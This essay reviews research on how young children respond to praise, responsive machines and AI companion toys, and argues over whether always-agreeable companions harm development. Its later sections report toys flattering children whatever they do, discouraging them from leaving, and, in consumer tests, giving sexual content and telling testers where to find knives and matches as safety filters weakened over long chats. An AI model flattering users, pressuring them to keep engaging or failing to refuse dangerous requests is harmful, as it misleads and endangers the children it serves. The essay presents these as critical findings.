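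Inflated praise adds an intensifier, as in "incredibly beautiful". In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Eddie Brummelman and colleagues found that adults are especially inclined to give it to children with low self-esteem, and that it made those children less likely to take on challenges. In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), Brummelman's group studied 120 Dutch parents and their children aged 7 to 11 and found that inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem in the children later.

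More modest praise isn't right for every child either. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, parents told children during a virtual-reality task that they had done well or incredibly well, or gave no praise. Compared with no praise, "You did well!" led children with lower self-esteem to try more varied movements after a failure, but it had the opposite effect on children with higher self-esteem. All the children in Brummelman's experiments were older than six, and a three-year-old may not hear "incredibly" as a standard she has to live up to. His findings are a reason for a toy not to use superlatives habitually, but a weaker reason than the evidence that preschoolers learn little from empty praise.

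### Four hard cases

Separating the timing of a response from its evaluation also works when a child is upset. Suppose a three-year-old cries because her tower has fallen. A toy that responds gently every time she cries is not flattering her, because it acknowledges a feeling without judging an act. Compton and Nagendran also note that validation is often the appropriate response. The distinction still holds if she is crying because she hit her brother and he hit her back. The toy can say that it sounds as though that hurt, and suggest finding a grown-up, without agreeing that her brother deserved to be hit. Withholding comfort until she behaved well would score higher on contingency but would be cruel, so the toy should vary its evaluation with what she does while staying kind to her throughout.

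A toy can join in pretend play without endorsing a false belief. A boy who announces that the sofa is a boat knows that it is a sofa, so a toy that plays along is only agreeing to play his game. A toy can also disagree inside the game, as when it plays a shopkeeper who has run out of bananas and the customer has to think of something else. The bigger risk is that the toy contributes too much to the game. Suskind points out that a child who makes up both halves of a conversation with a silent bear does more thinking than one who supplies only half. A toy that agrees the sofa is a boat should therefore still let the boy decide where it goes.

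A sincere false belief calls for a different response. Suppose a five-year-old says that the moon follows her car. Asaba and colleagues describe research in which children of three to five preferred to learn from people who had named familiar objects correctly, so a toy that agrees with obvious errors may lose her trust. When she can't check the claim, agreement may leave her with the error. The toy could disagree warmly by saying that it really does look that way and then asking whether the moon follows her friend's car too. Her view that broccoli is disgusting needs no correction, because it is a matter of taste. If she asks whether Father Christmas is real, the toy would do better to send the question to her parents than to answer it.

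The clearest case for refusal is a child who says she is going to hit the cat and demands that the toy tell her to do it. The toy should say no at once, because silence would leave her without a timely response and teach her nothing about the act. The research on toddlers' conflicts favours adding a reason, such as that hitting hurts the cat, and an alternative, such as stamping her feet or fetching a grown-up. The toy can't hold her hand back as a parent could, so fetching someone matters more than persuading her. With only a microphone, it also can't tell whether the cat is real or stuffed. It should object anyway, because a mistaken objection only briefly spoils a game, while mistaken agreement means a real cat gets hit and the child may get scratched.

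## Whether young children treat a responsive machine as a social partner

The way a toy praises, refuses or comforts a child can affect her social development only if she applies what she learns from the toy to people. Children don't do this with everything that responds to them. For example, a toddler who learns that a lift comes whenever she presses the button does not then expect her grandmother to come every time she calls.

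A toy could change how a child expects others to behave even if she doesn't mistake it for a person. It might be enough that she counts it, along with her brother and her teacher, among the things that talk and listen. She could also pick up a habit from using it, such as giving orders, while knowing that it is a machine. But a child who calls the toy her friend might still not expect other people to behave like it, just as she knows that one grandparent hands out biscuits and the other doesn't.

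Noticing that a machine responds, learning words or facts from it, and forming expectations about people from it are different things. Experiments clearly show that babies notice when a machine responds. Children can learn from machines by about age three, but the results for toddlers are mixed. There is much less evidence that a machine's manner changes what young children expect of people.

### Babies who follow a robot's turn

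Towards the end of their first year, babies reliably look where another person is looking. Many psychologists take this gaze following as an early sign that the baby treats that person as someone who can see or who means to show the baby something. If babies also look where a machine turns, they may be treating it similarly.

In *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem*, Movellan and Watson (2002) describe an experiment they ran in 1986 with 28 babies aged about ten months. Each baby sat on their mother's lap in front of a robot head, which had no eyes, only a different abstract pattern on each side. For 14 babies, the robot flashed or made sounds when the baby vocalised or moved suddenly, and it turned towards sounds in the room. Movellan watched the baby and signalled these vocalisations and movements to the computer with a joystick. Each of the other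 14 babies got the same lights, sounds and turns as a baby in the responsive group, but at times unrelated to their own behaviour.

After three and a half minutes, the robot turned to one side four times, staying there for seven seconds each time. Babies who had met the responsive robot looked in the same direction in 32 percent of these trials, compared with 18 percent for the other group. They had also vocalised or moved suddenly about ten times a minute while getting to know the robot, compared with about twice a minute in the other group. One baby laughed and "conversed" with it so loudly that a staff member came in to see what was wrong.

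The gaze result is fairly weak evidence by itself. Movellan and Watson used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted difference to reach significance, and they excluded one pair of babies because of an extreme score. In about two-thirds of trials, even babies with the responsive robot did not follow its gaze.

*Whose gaze will infants follow?* (Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 1998) reports a larger experiment with 83 babies aged 12 months. Most faced a brown, furry, dog-sized lump on a hidden turntable. For some babies it had eyes, a nose and ears, and for others it had no face. It either beeped when the baby made a sound and flashed when the baby moved, or replayed the beeps and flashes that another baby had triggered. Another group faced an adult stranger who responded with words and winks.

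After a minute, the adult or object turned 45 degrees to one side. The researchers counted each baby's looks in that direction and subtracted looks in the other direction, so a score of zero means the turn made no difference.

| What the baby faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
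| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

Babies followed the turn of a faceless object if it had responded to them, about as readily as they followed a person's. But they also followed the turn of an unresponsive object if it had a face. Nearly every toy sold as a companion has a face, so a one-year-old might follow the turn of an ordinary teddy bear that beeped at random. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that babies treat a responsive bear as more of a social partner than an unresponsive one.

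The responsive objects had another advantage, because babies had already seen an adult apparently chatting with them. Before each session, an assistant greeted the object and asked how it was. The responsive version beeped in reply, while the unresponsive version stayed silent and still. Beier and Carey later found that watching a contingent exchange between others only sometimes leads observers to see an intentional agent, so it is unclear whether the greeting mattered.

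A later experiment avoided both the greeting and the human operator. In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants*, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues sat 36 babies in front of a screen that showed an abstract object with a bulge at one end. An eye tracker followed each baby's gaze. For 18 babies, the object wriggled and made a sound whenever they looked at it for a fraction of a second. The other 18 watched a recording of what a baby in the first group had seen. After several wriggles, the object turned towards one of two other objects lower on the screen.

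Of the babies whose looks had controlled the central object, 15 looked first at the object it had turned towards more often than at the other one, and only one did the reverse. Among those who watched recordings, the split was 10 to 7. Both groups spent about the same share of the turn looking at the central object, so inattention does not explain the difference. Responses timed to a baby's looks can therefore make an eight-month-old follow the turn of a shape that has no face or voice.

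Researchers disagree about why babies respond socially to objects that react to them. Johnson and colleagues think contingency leads babies to credit the object with intentions. Deligianni and colleagues suggest that it gives babies the illusion of being addressed. Movellan and Watson think babies sort things by how they respond and then use whatever behaviour has worked with similar things. Such a group might include some people, the family dog and certain toys but exclude other people, and babies could form it without any idea of a mind.

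On all these accounts, babies do with a machine what they have learned, or were born ready, to do with people. Critics of AI companions worry that children will also apply to people what they learn from machines. None of these experiments tested that. They lasted minutes, and the researchers did not look at how the babies behaved with anyone afterwards.

### The toy car that answered babbling

A more recent experiment examined what babies come to expect of a machine. Julia Venditti, Michael Goldstein and colleagues put more than 60 babies aged seven and eight months in a large playroom (Dean, 2024, *Timely responses—even from a car—drive babies' learning*, Cornell University news release). Each baby was with a caregiver and either a remote-controlled car or a stranger.

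For some babies, the car or stranger responded to babbling. The car rolled forward and played a vowel sound, while the stranger made a similar sound, smiled and touched the baby's shoulder. Both responded to the same share of babbles as the baby's own caregiver did, which averaged 50 to 60 percent in the laboratory's earlier work. For other babies, the car or stranger made the same responses on a schedule unrelated to the babbling. After ten minutes, the car or stranger stopped responding for two minutes.

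All the groups then became more vocal, but the babies whose responsive car had stopped became the most vocal. They babbled at the car, grabbed it and moved it about. They also gave it most of their attention, while babies in the other groups looked more to their caregivers. Goldstein concludes that babies are born with "a contingency detector", which is simpler than knowledge of people.

The babies clearly expected the car to respond, but it is less clear that they saw it as a social partner. Babies also kick harder for a while after a mobile stops working. Xu and Triesch describe a study of babies aged three to four and a half months in which only those whose brain activity showed surprise at the missing effect kicked harder. A baby can evidently try to restart something without treating it as a social partner. The babies also reacted more strongly to the car than to the stranger, whereas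 one might expect similar reactions if they had simply treated the car as a person. This may be because they already knew that people sometimes stop responding.

Two similar experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Did I just do that?*, six-month-olds learned within five minutes that their voices made coloured shapes appear on a tablet, a contingency the researchers describe as not social. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* used a plush monkey that repeated whatever sounds the baby made. Thirty babies aged five to six months vocalised more and more over three minutes with the monkey. When an experimenter switched it off, they showed no statistically significant burst of extra vocalising. The researchers had excluded another 24 babies for fussing or crying, so the results describe only the calmer babies.

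The car experiment provides little evidence about constant responsiveness, because the car ignored a large share of babbles, as parents do. Its results may not apply to older children either. Goldstein suspects that this openness to anything responsive begins at around five months and fades as children learn to talk, and he doubts that the experiment would work with two-year-olds.

### What babies and toddlers learn from screens

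Babies notice a contingency within minutes, but learning language from it is harder. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether American nine-month-olds could pick up the sounds of Mandarin. Babies of that age are losing the ability to distinguish sounds their own language doesn't use. Native speakers read to the babies and played with them in 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, using each baby's name and making eye contact. A comparison group had the same sessions in English.

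The researchers then tested whether the babies could hear the difference between two Mandarin consonants. The 10 babies who finished the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7 percent, and the 11 in the English group scored 56.7 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

Another 28 babies completed the same number of sessions with video or audio-only recordings of the same speakers. They heard about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with about 33,000 for the babies who met the speakers, but learned nothing measurable. Observers also rated their attention lower on a five-point scale, at 2.8 for video and 1.5 for audio alone, compared with 3.5 for live Mandarin.

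The babies in this experiment did not learn language from recordings, which could not respond to them. The live speakers did respond, but they were also physically present and more interesting to watch, so the results do not show which of these made the difference. The experiment did not test a machine that responds to the baby, so it does not show that babies cannot learn language from machines, though people often cite it as evidence of this.

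Video chat helps separate responsiveness from physical presence, because the person responds but is not in the room. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff used it in *Skype Me!* (2014), a study of children aged 24 to 30 months. According to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, an experimenter taught the children four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for an unfamiliar turning action. She did so in person, by video chat or in a recording of her chat with another child. The researchers then showed two film clips side by side, asked "Where is meeping?" and recorded where the children looked. Children learned the verbs in person and by video chat, but not from the recording. Hirsh-Pasek, quoted by SRCD (2013), stressed "back-and-forth responsive interactions with caring adults".

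However, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) found in *Let's Chat* that responsiveness on a screen was not enough to help toddlers learn a new word. They divided 176 children of about 24 or 30 months among four conditions, in which a speaker was either in the room or on video and either responded to the child or followed a script. She put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" The child had to work out that the word meant the hidden object and later pick that object out.

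Both age groups learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room, and the older children also learned it from one who ignored their reactions. Neither group learned it from video, whether or not the speaker responded. At least for the older group, the speaker's presence in the room mattered more than the speaker's responsiveness.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Roseberry's task asked children to match a word to an action on a screen, whereas Troseth's asked them to follow a speaker's gaze to a hidden object and apply the word to real things. Roseberry's children also played with the experimenter before the lesson. In earlier work by Troseth's group, five minutes of conversation and games with a woman on live video was enough for 24-month-olds to use what she told them to find a hidden object. The children in *Let's Chat* had no such introduction and had not used video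 chat before. Toddlers may need to learn that a person on a screen can respond to them before they can learn from that person.

In all these studies, the responsive partner on the screen was a person who understood what the child was doing. An AI companion can respond promptly and still misunderstand, so the results from video chat may not apply to a talking toy.

### Preschoolers learning from machines

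Children between three and six learn from machines more easily, according to Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, in PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026). By this age, responsiveness may matter less for some kinds of learning. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* compared a reader in the room, a reader on video chat and a recorded reader who only seemed to respond, and the children did equally well with each. Experience probably helps. The same paper cites a finding that three- and five-year-olds were more likely to answer characters' questions in *Blue's Clues*, a television show that pauses for replies, if they had watched it before.

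Conversational software can also help children understand a story. In *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022), Ying Xu and colleagues assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either a smart speaker or an adult. In half the sessions, the reader asked questions during the story and responded to the answers. The questions improved children's understanding about as much when the speaker asked them as when the adult did. But the software asked prepared questions about one story, and an AI companion that can talk about anything has many more chances to go off topic or make a mistake.

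Contingency still affects which machine a preschooler prefers to learn from. In *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants* (2016), Cynthia Breazeal, Paul Harris and colleagues had two robots tell children aged three to five about unfamiliar animals. The children paid more attention to the robot whose movements were better timed to their own behaviour, and they were more receptive to what it told them.

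Some preschoolers trust a robot over a person. In *When Is It Right for a Robot to Be Wrong?* (2024), Rebecca Stower and colleagues showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human naming objects. When only one had named familiar objects correctly, children tended to believe that one about new objects, but when both had been right, they tended to believe the robot. The robot was also more popular as a social partner, and its mistakes did not seem to make children like it less. However, the children saw the robot only on video, and its novelty may have been part of its appeal.

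A child can trust information from a robot without thinking the robot is alive. Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues found in *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023) that five-year-olds preferred learning from an accurate robot to learning from an inaccurate human, although they generally knew that the robot had machinery inside. Three-year-olds had no clear preference and were less sure what was inside the robot.

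### Whether children think a device is a friend

Many children say that a talking device could be a friend. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, cites a 2021 study in which children aged 6 to 10 answered questions about a familiar voice assistant. Forty-six percent believed that it could think, 65 percent that it could be a friend and 41 percent that they could trust it with a secret. Forty-eight percent thought it would be good to spend time with when they were lonely.

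The two figures differ by 19 points, so at least 19 percent of the children accepted the assistant as a possible friend without saying it could think. "Friend" may therefore mean less to some children than adults assume. A six-year-old who calls the assistant her friend might say the same of a blanket or a goldfish. We cannot tell from her answer whether she expects the assistant to have wishes, or whether she would be surprised if a classmate behaved differently.

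The study also covered children older than most of those considered here, and voice assistants from before companions based on large language models became common. Younger children might be more inclined to see a mind in a device, and a toy that remembers their names and asks about their day gives them more reason to. Radesky and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of overtrust, one of five risks they describe. They argue that children who overtrust a device, especially one they feel attached to, are more likely to follow its advice. That could happen even if the device never changed how a child treated people.

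### From machines to people

To find out whether children carry behavior over from a machine to people, researchers have to watch them with people afterwards. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues did this in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021). An animated character on a tablet talked with 22 children aged 5 to 10 and sometimes began to speak very slowly. It taught the children to say a made-up word, "bungo", to speed it up again. Later, each child's parent and a researcher also began to speak very slowly.

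About two-thirds of the children said "bungo", the word for hurrying up a cartoon, to their parent, but fewer than one in five said it to the researcher. Many seemed to enjoy it as a joke. So children can carry a habit of speech from a machine to a person after a single session, but they are selective about whom they use it with. Most apparently thought the word was fine to say to a parent but rude to say to a stranger.

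The experiment used one odd word that the children knew was new. Children would find a companion's patience or constant praise harder to notice, and so perhaps harder to separate from how other people behave. Ibrahim's experiments with flattering chatbots tested only adults. A comparable trial with four-year-olds could give families companions that differ only in how readily they agree. Researchers could then watch each child play with an unfamiliar child who wants the same toy truck.

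## How today's AI toys respond to young children

Researchers have observed children using AI toys in only a few studies. The toys were usually agreeable, but they also misheard children, talked over them and missed how they felt, and the children did most of the repair. The toys therefore only partly matched the perfect partner that people fear a child will get used to, one that answers at once, understands her and goes along with whatever she wants.

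### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published the first systematic study of conversational AI toys and children up to age five. They had run the play sessions in spring 2025 with 14 children aged three to five, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys*, a WIRED article. The toy was Gabbo, a soft robot from Curio. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the researchers filmed the children at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. They kept the study small to examine the play closely, so it can show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

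Many of the children's reactions were affectionate. They hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that these reactions may only reflect a vivid imagination, since children also kiss toys that can't talk.

Gabbo had more trouble with conversation. It sometimes ignored children who interrupted it, mistook a parent's voice for the child's, or failed to respond when a child said something important about feelings. Several children became visibly frustrated. Gabbo also worked poorly when more than one person was playing, which is a problem in a toy for three-year-olds, who usually have someone else in the room.

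Three of the exchanges show how these failures look to a child. In the first, a three-year-old said "I'm sad." Gabbo misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going", then asked what to talk about next. Its cheerful reply was a clear mismatch with the child's sadness, and it couldn't see the child's face. The researchers note that the reply may have suggested to the child that the sadness didn't matter.

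In the second, a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you" and it replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The reply didn't match the child's affection, and mishearing probably doesn't explain it. The wording suggests that the word "love" triggered a safety rule, or that the model repeated part of its hidden instructions. Gabbo avoided falsely claiming to love the child back, but it could have done that and still been kind.

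In the third, a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. The toy said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. This was a mismatch even if nobody was upset, because the toy responded literally to pretend play. It could have rejoined the game by asking what was inside.

Gabbo repaired none of the three mismatches. It changed the subject twice, and after "I love you" it asked the five-year-old how to proceed, leaving the repair to the child. The university's account doesn't describe a child or parent repairing them either, though an adult may have stepped in afterwards. Goodacre worries that children may start sharing their feelings with a toy instead of a grown-up and then get no comfort from either.

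The researchers also surveyed early years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. Most parents and educators thought that AI toys could help children's communication skills. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on the views of people working in the sector, reports that they thought the toys might have a role in language but were unsuitable as friends. In the survey, 69 percent of practitioners said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children. The play sessions give some reason to doubt that the toys would help with communication, since a toy that can't follow a three-year-old's speech is not much use for practising it.

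### Children who wanted the toy to stop

Older children had similar trouble with Curio's toys, but they challenged them. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025. Eight children aged 6 to 11 played in small groups with Gabbo, Grem or a toy rocket named Grok. Only one child was six, so most were older than the children considered here. They also belonged to a group that helps researchers design technology, which probably made them more willing than most children to criticize the toys.

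The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them hugged it.

Children found it harder to turn a toy off. The adults had explained that the phrase for this was "go to sleep". A boy the researchers call Elias said "Go to bed" instead, then asked the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When another toy played a song nobody wanted, a boy called Joon politely asked for a different one, said "stop" several times, then tried "go to sleep". Other children spoke louder, shook the toy or banged it on the head.

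One of the few successful repairs came when Elias and his partner gave up trying to interrupt the toy. It kept offering topics, including "something funny", so they asked it for jokes. It told one about a rocket school, and for a moment the boys and the toy seemed to be playing the same game. Only the boys adjusted, although in Tronick's account of repair either partner can do so.

The toys expressed approval much more reliably than they followed what children said. When Elias said he was smarter than the toy, it told him he was really smart. Children called the toys "ugly" and "dumb" and joked about throwing one in the ocean, and the toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When Joon talked about killing Grok, the toy misrecognised this as "killing rocks" and gave unrelated information. These toys did badly on both kinds of contingency, because they kept talking when a child wanted quiet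 and responded approvingly whether the child was kind or rude.

Dangol and colleagues think that the lack of consequences encouraged the children to go further. That is plausible, since the insults did escalate, but no group had a toy that objected, for comparison. The children were also annoyed, among friends and curious about the toy's limits, which could also explain the escalation. The sessions can't show whether any of them would talk that way to a classmate. Elias called the toy "fake" after it complimented his intelligence. The empty praise seems to have made him trust it less, though a three-year-old might not draw the same conclusion.

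The researchers also gave the children unfinished comics and asked what would happen next. In one, a toy reveals a child's secret to the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then putting it in the bin, while a girl called Ivy wanted an apology and decided not to tell it secrets again. In another, a toy forgets the child's friends and offers a better memory for a monthly fee. A girl called Sofia asked whether she would really need to pay $4.99. In their responses to the comics, these children held the toy to the standards they would apply to a friend. Critics fear that children will instead lower their standards for friends to match the toy.

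### Repairs that hold for one turn

A correction is of limited use if the toy soon forgets it. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *If My Toy Could Talk*, with 76 children aged seven to nine at summer programmes in five US elementary schools. Each child brought in a favourite toy, uploaded a photograph of it and described its job, personality and rules. A chatbot then played the toy on a computer, and the child talked to it by typing or speaking.

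The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 of the children, in which the chatbot did not respond as the child evidently expected. In 36 of them, it forgot or contradicted an established fact about the child or the toy, such as a name. In 12, it misunderstood, ignored or refused a request. Seven episodes concerned facts, mostly about a story the class was reading, and three concerned what the toy could do or was willing to talk about. The table shows how the children responded, and a child could respond in several ways in one episode.

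| Child's response | Episodes (of 58) | Children (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, reminded or explained | 48 | 25 |
| Repeated, insisted or objected | 30 | 21 |
| Checked whether the correction had worked | 17 | 14 |
| Changed the toy's settings and tried again | 3 | 3 |
| Gave up or moved on | 5 | 5 |

Xiao and colleagues distinguish local repair from persistent repair. When a child tells the toy "Your name is Will," the repair is local if the toy answers as Will on the next turn, and persistent if it still does so after a long conversation about sharks. In most episodes, the child never went back to check whether the repair had lasted.

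The difference arises partly because the language model doesn't learn from a conversation as a person does. On each turn, the software sends it the saved settings and recent messages, and the model writes a reply from those. A correction made only in the conversation can be lost as newer messages replace it, while the software sends one saved in the settings every time. Even then, the toy can still answer wrongly. One child gave a toy the job of fisherman, asked whether it was a fisherman and was told it wasn't. The child rewrote the settings, asked "What about now?", got another wrong answer and rewrote them again.

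The study probably exaggerates how much a good commercial toy would forget. The chatbot ran on a version of Meta's Llama that is tiny by current standards, with about three billion parameters. The researchers also inserted factual errors into some replies on one day, for a lesson on AI mistakes, so some of the seven factual episodes may have been deliberate. The rate of correction is high partly because the researchers used a child's objection as one of the signs of an episode. These episodes contain only about 8 percent of the recorded messages.

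The chatbot could also disagree with children. When one child claimed that the caterpillar in the picture book *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate two pears on Wednesday, the chatbot replied that he ate them on Tuesday. The child then added a rule that it should point out mistakes and tried again, and it gave the same correction. So even a small model can contradict a child when it has the facts, which it had here because a teacher had uploaded the story.

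Children of seven to nine can restate a request, argue and run a test. A three-year-old is less able to do these things. She may not know that the toy has misheard her, and she can't edit its settings. The older children's persistence therefore doesn't show how well a younger child would cope, and the frustration in the Cambridge sessions suggests that some younger children cope badly.

### Claims of friendship and pressure to stay

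Consumer groups have tested more toys than researchers have, usually with adults posing as children and trying to provoke bad answers. These tests can show that a toy is able to give such answers, but a child might play with it for weeks without hearing one.

In 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested four toys: Curio's Grok, the robots Miko 3 and Robot MINI, and FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma. Their makers aimed them at children of ages ranging from 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. All four called themselves the user's friend, buddy or companion, according to the education blogger Joanne Jacobs. Fairplay's advisory from the same year reports that Gabbo tells children it is their "friendly, trustworthy buddy". But Gabbo answered "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines.

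Common Sense Media's testers got similar responses. When they said "I think you're my best friend", toys agreed, and one replied, "I really look forward to our chats" (CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026)). The test accounts were set to ages 6 to 13, so a toy with a younger setting might have answered differently. According to CapRadio, Common Sense Media concluded that makers deliberately design the toys to feel like companions rather than tools.

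PIRG also said that two toys at times discouraged its testers from leaving, as quoted by the data blog FlowingData (2025). According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, PIRG also wrote that some toys "act dismayed" when a user has to leave. The tests don't show whether the makers intended this or the models learned it from the way people say goodbye.

The complaint that these toys always agree doesn't fit the times when they press a child to stay. If she says she has to go for dinner, an agreeable toy would say goodbye. Unlike the father who wanted to leave the sandpit, the toy has no need for her to accommodate. If she stays to spare its feelings, it gains nothing, although its maker might profit from another ten minutes of play.

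### Toys that fail to refuse

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next report, in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) says that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, suggested where a family might keep plastic bags and proposed checking those places together.

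Agreeableness is most dangerous in cases like these. A chatbot should usually help when someone asks where to find something, but these toys did so regardless of what the thing was or who was asking. Their safety filters also became less reliable as conversations went on. One likely reason is that the maker's instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they make up a shrinking share of the text the model is responding to. Four-year-olds often ask for the same thing many times, so a refusal that holds only at first is a poor safeguard.

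Makers can fix AI toys' failure to refuse inappropriate conversations. In 2025, FoloToy's bear, Kumma, would talk at length about sex and tell users where to find knives and matches, and the company temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. A year later, Daily Voice reports, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. Alilo had also promised a review after the 2025 tests, but its bunny failed again. Retailers may now press slower companies to improve. Ulanoff (2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon was pulling many AI toys from its store and introducing stricter checks on new ones.

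### When the company closes

A child can't repair the loss of an AI toy that stops working because its maker has closed. Moxie was a small companion robot for children of about 5 to 10. Its maker, Embodied, sold it for several hundred dollars and said it would help children with social and emotional skills. The robot needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had collapsed, that the company was closing and that their robots would soon stop working. It also gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Some parents posted videos of children crying at the news.

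Moxie could respond to a child only while other people paid to run its service, and once the service stopped, the child could do nothing to restart it. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. This could get the robot working again in households with the technical skill to set it up, but the child still depended on adults.

Children also grieve when they lose ordinary teddy bears. But a child mostly imagines her bear's character, so she can give it to another bear or keep telling stories about the one she lost. Moxie's voice and memories were part of a system that children couldn't access. The videos show that some children were upset at the time, but not how long they stayed upset or whether the loss changed how they felt about people.

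### What better technology would fix

Some of the faults these studies found in the toys should fade quickly. Joon, who had struggled to stop the unwanted song, said that Amazon's Alexa "interrupts less" and "responds faster", so better listening was already available. Newer models can work directly from sound, which carries tone of voice, instead of from a transcript. They can also reply sooner and let a speaker interrupt. Curio already sells a second-generation Gabbo. A toy with a strong current model and a decent microphone should mishear "I'm sad" less often and remember that its name is Will, but the maker has to pay for both.

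Other faults come from what the toy is instructed to do. A faster model could still refuse an imaginary present, press a child to stay or call itself her best friend. It might understand an insult and still reply with a compliment. Improving only the listening would therefore bring toys closer to the partner critics describe, which understands everything a child says and approves of all of it.

A toy would need more than better speech recognition to read a child well. It would need a camera to see her face and posture, which many parents would reasonably refuse. Even a toy that correctly recognizes the words "I'm sad" still has to respond appropriately, such as by asking what happened and suggesting that she tell a grown-up.

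## The argument that an always-agreeable companion harms development

The case against an always-agreeable companion will matter more as AI toys get better at listening. Hirsh-Pasek, Suskind, Romeo and Roche have made it in pieces, in commentaries, interviews and Suskind's book *Human Raised* (2026). Put in order, it has five premises:

1. The child takes the companion as a social partner.
2. The companion offers little disagreement, few limits and little repair.
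3. Children need these experiences to learn to regulate emotion and get on with others.
4. Time with the companion displaces such experience, or changes what the child expects of people.
5. The child's other relationships do not make up for it.

If all five are true, an always-agreeable companion will harm a child's social development.

Critics have stated each of these premises. Roche and colleagues write that "a good fake could very well trick a baby", and ask whether a child used to a bot will "ever choose to leave their AI friend for a real one". At a Brookings webinar, Suskind called AI companions "sycophantic and perfectly agreeable", and contrasted them with the "rupture and repair cycles that happen hundreds of times in childhood". In the Associated Press article *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, she says the biggest consideration is not only what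 a toy does but "what it replaces". Romeo and Roche, quoted by the University of Maryland, say development is about "presence", which they think an AI model can never provide.

The fourth premise contains two arguments that need different remedies. The first is that a companion can displace time with people. Television does this without the child thinking of it as a friend, and a toy that argued would take up as much time as one that agreed. If displacement is the problem, the remedy is to use the companion less rather than make it less agreeable. The second argument is that an agreeable companion changes what the child expects of people, and agreeableness matters only if this is true.

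### Social partners and the need for friction

Babies look where a machine turns if it has responded to them, and preschoolers learn from accurate robots, but hardly anyone has tested whether young children use the manners they learn from a machine with people. Suskind relies partly on Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, which holds that social interaction primes children's brains to learn. According to NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), Suskind thinks AI can open this gate in a way earlier technologies could not. Hirsh-Pasek is more tentative, and told the Brookings webinar that she was working on a study of whether children would be fooled.

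Todd Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, worries about companions that never say no, never misunderstand and never leave. Current toys often misunderstand children, and children lost Moxie when its maker closed. But these toys do rarely disagree or set limits. Suskind expects some makers to build in friction deliberately, but doubts that anyone understands it well enough to get the amount right.

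Quick repair in infancy is associated with secure attachment, and toddlers in secure relationships have more constructive conflicts with their mothers, but no study shows how much friction a child needs. If every bit of friction helps development, a child loses something whenever an always-agreeable companion reduces it. But if children need only a certain amount, a child who already gets enough can miss a little without harm, and the argument is much weaker.

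Hirsh-Pasek's own examples suggest that most children meet plenty of disappointments without anyone having to arrange them. Another child reaches the swing first, or a parent at the supermarket heads for the vegetables instead of the ice cream.

### Electronic toys, phones and parents' talk

The best experiment on whether toys displace parents' talk predates language models. In *Association of the type of toy used during play* (Sosa, 2016), 26 parents played at home with their babies, aged 10 to 16 months, in 15-minute sessions with electronic toys, traditional toys and books. Parents said about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the traditional toys and 67 with the books. They also answered their babies less often when the toys were electronic.

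*Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* found that children with and without autism said less and used fewer different words with electronic toys than with traditional ones. The electronic toys' talking and singing often interrupted the children or left them no time to reply. *Dyadic Interactions, Communication and Regulation Skills* found that toddlers in Buenos Aires and their caregivers communicated more when they played with traditional toys than when they used a mobile phone.

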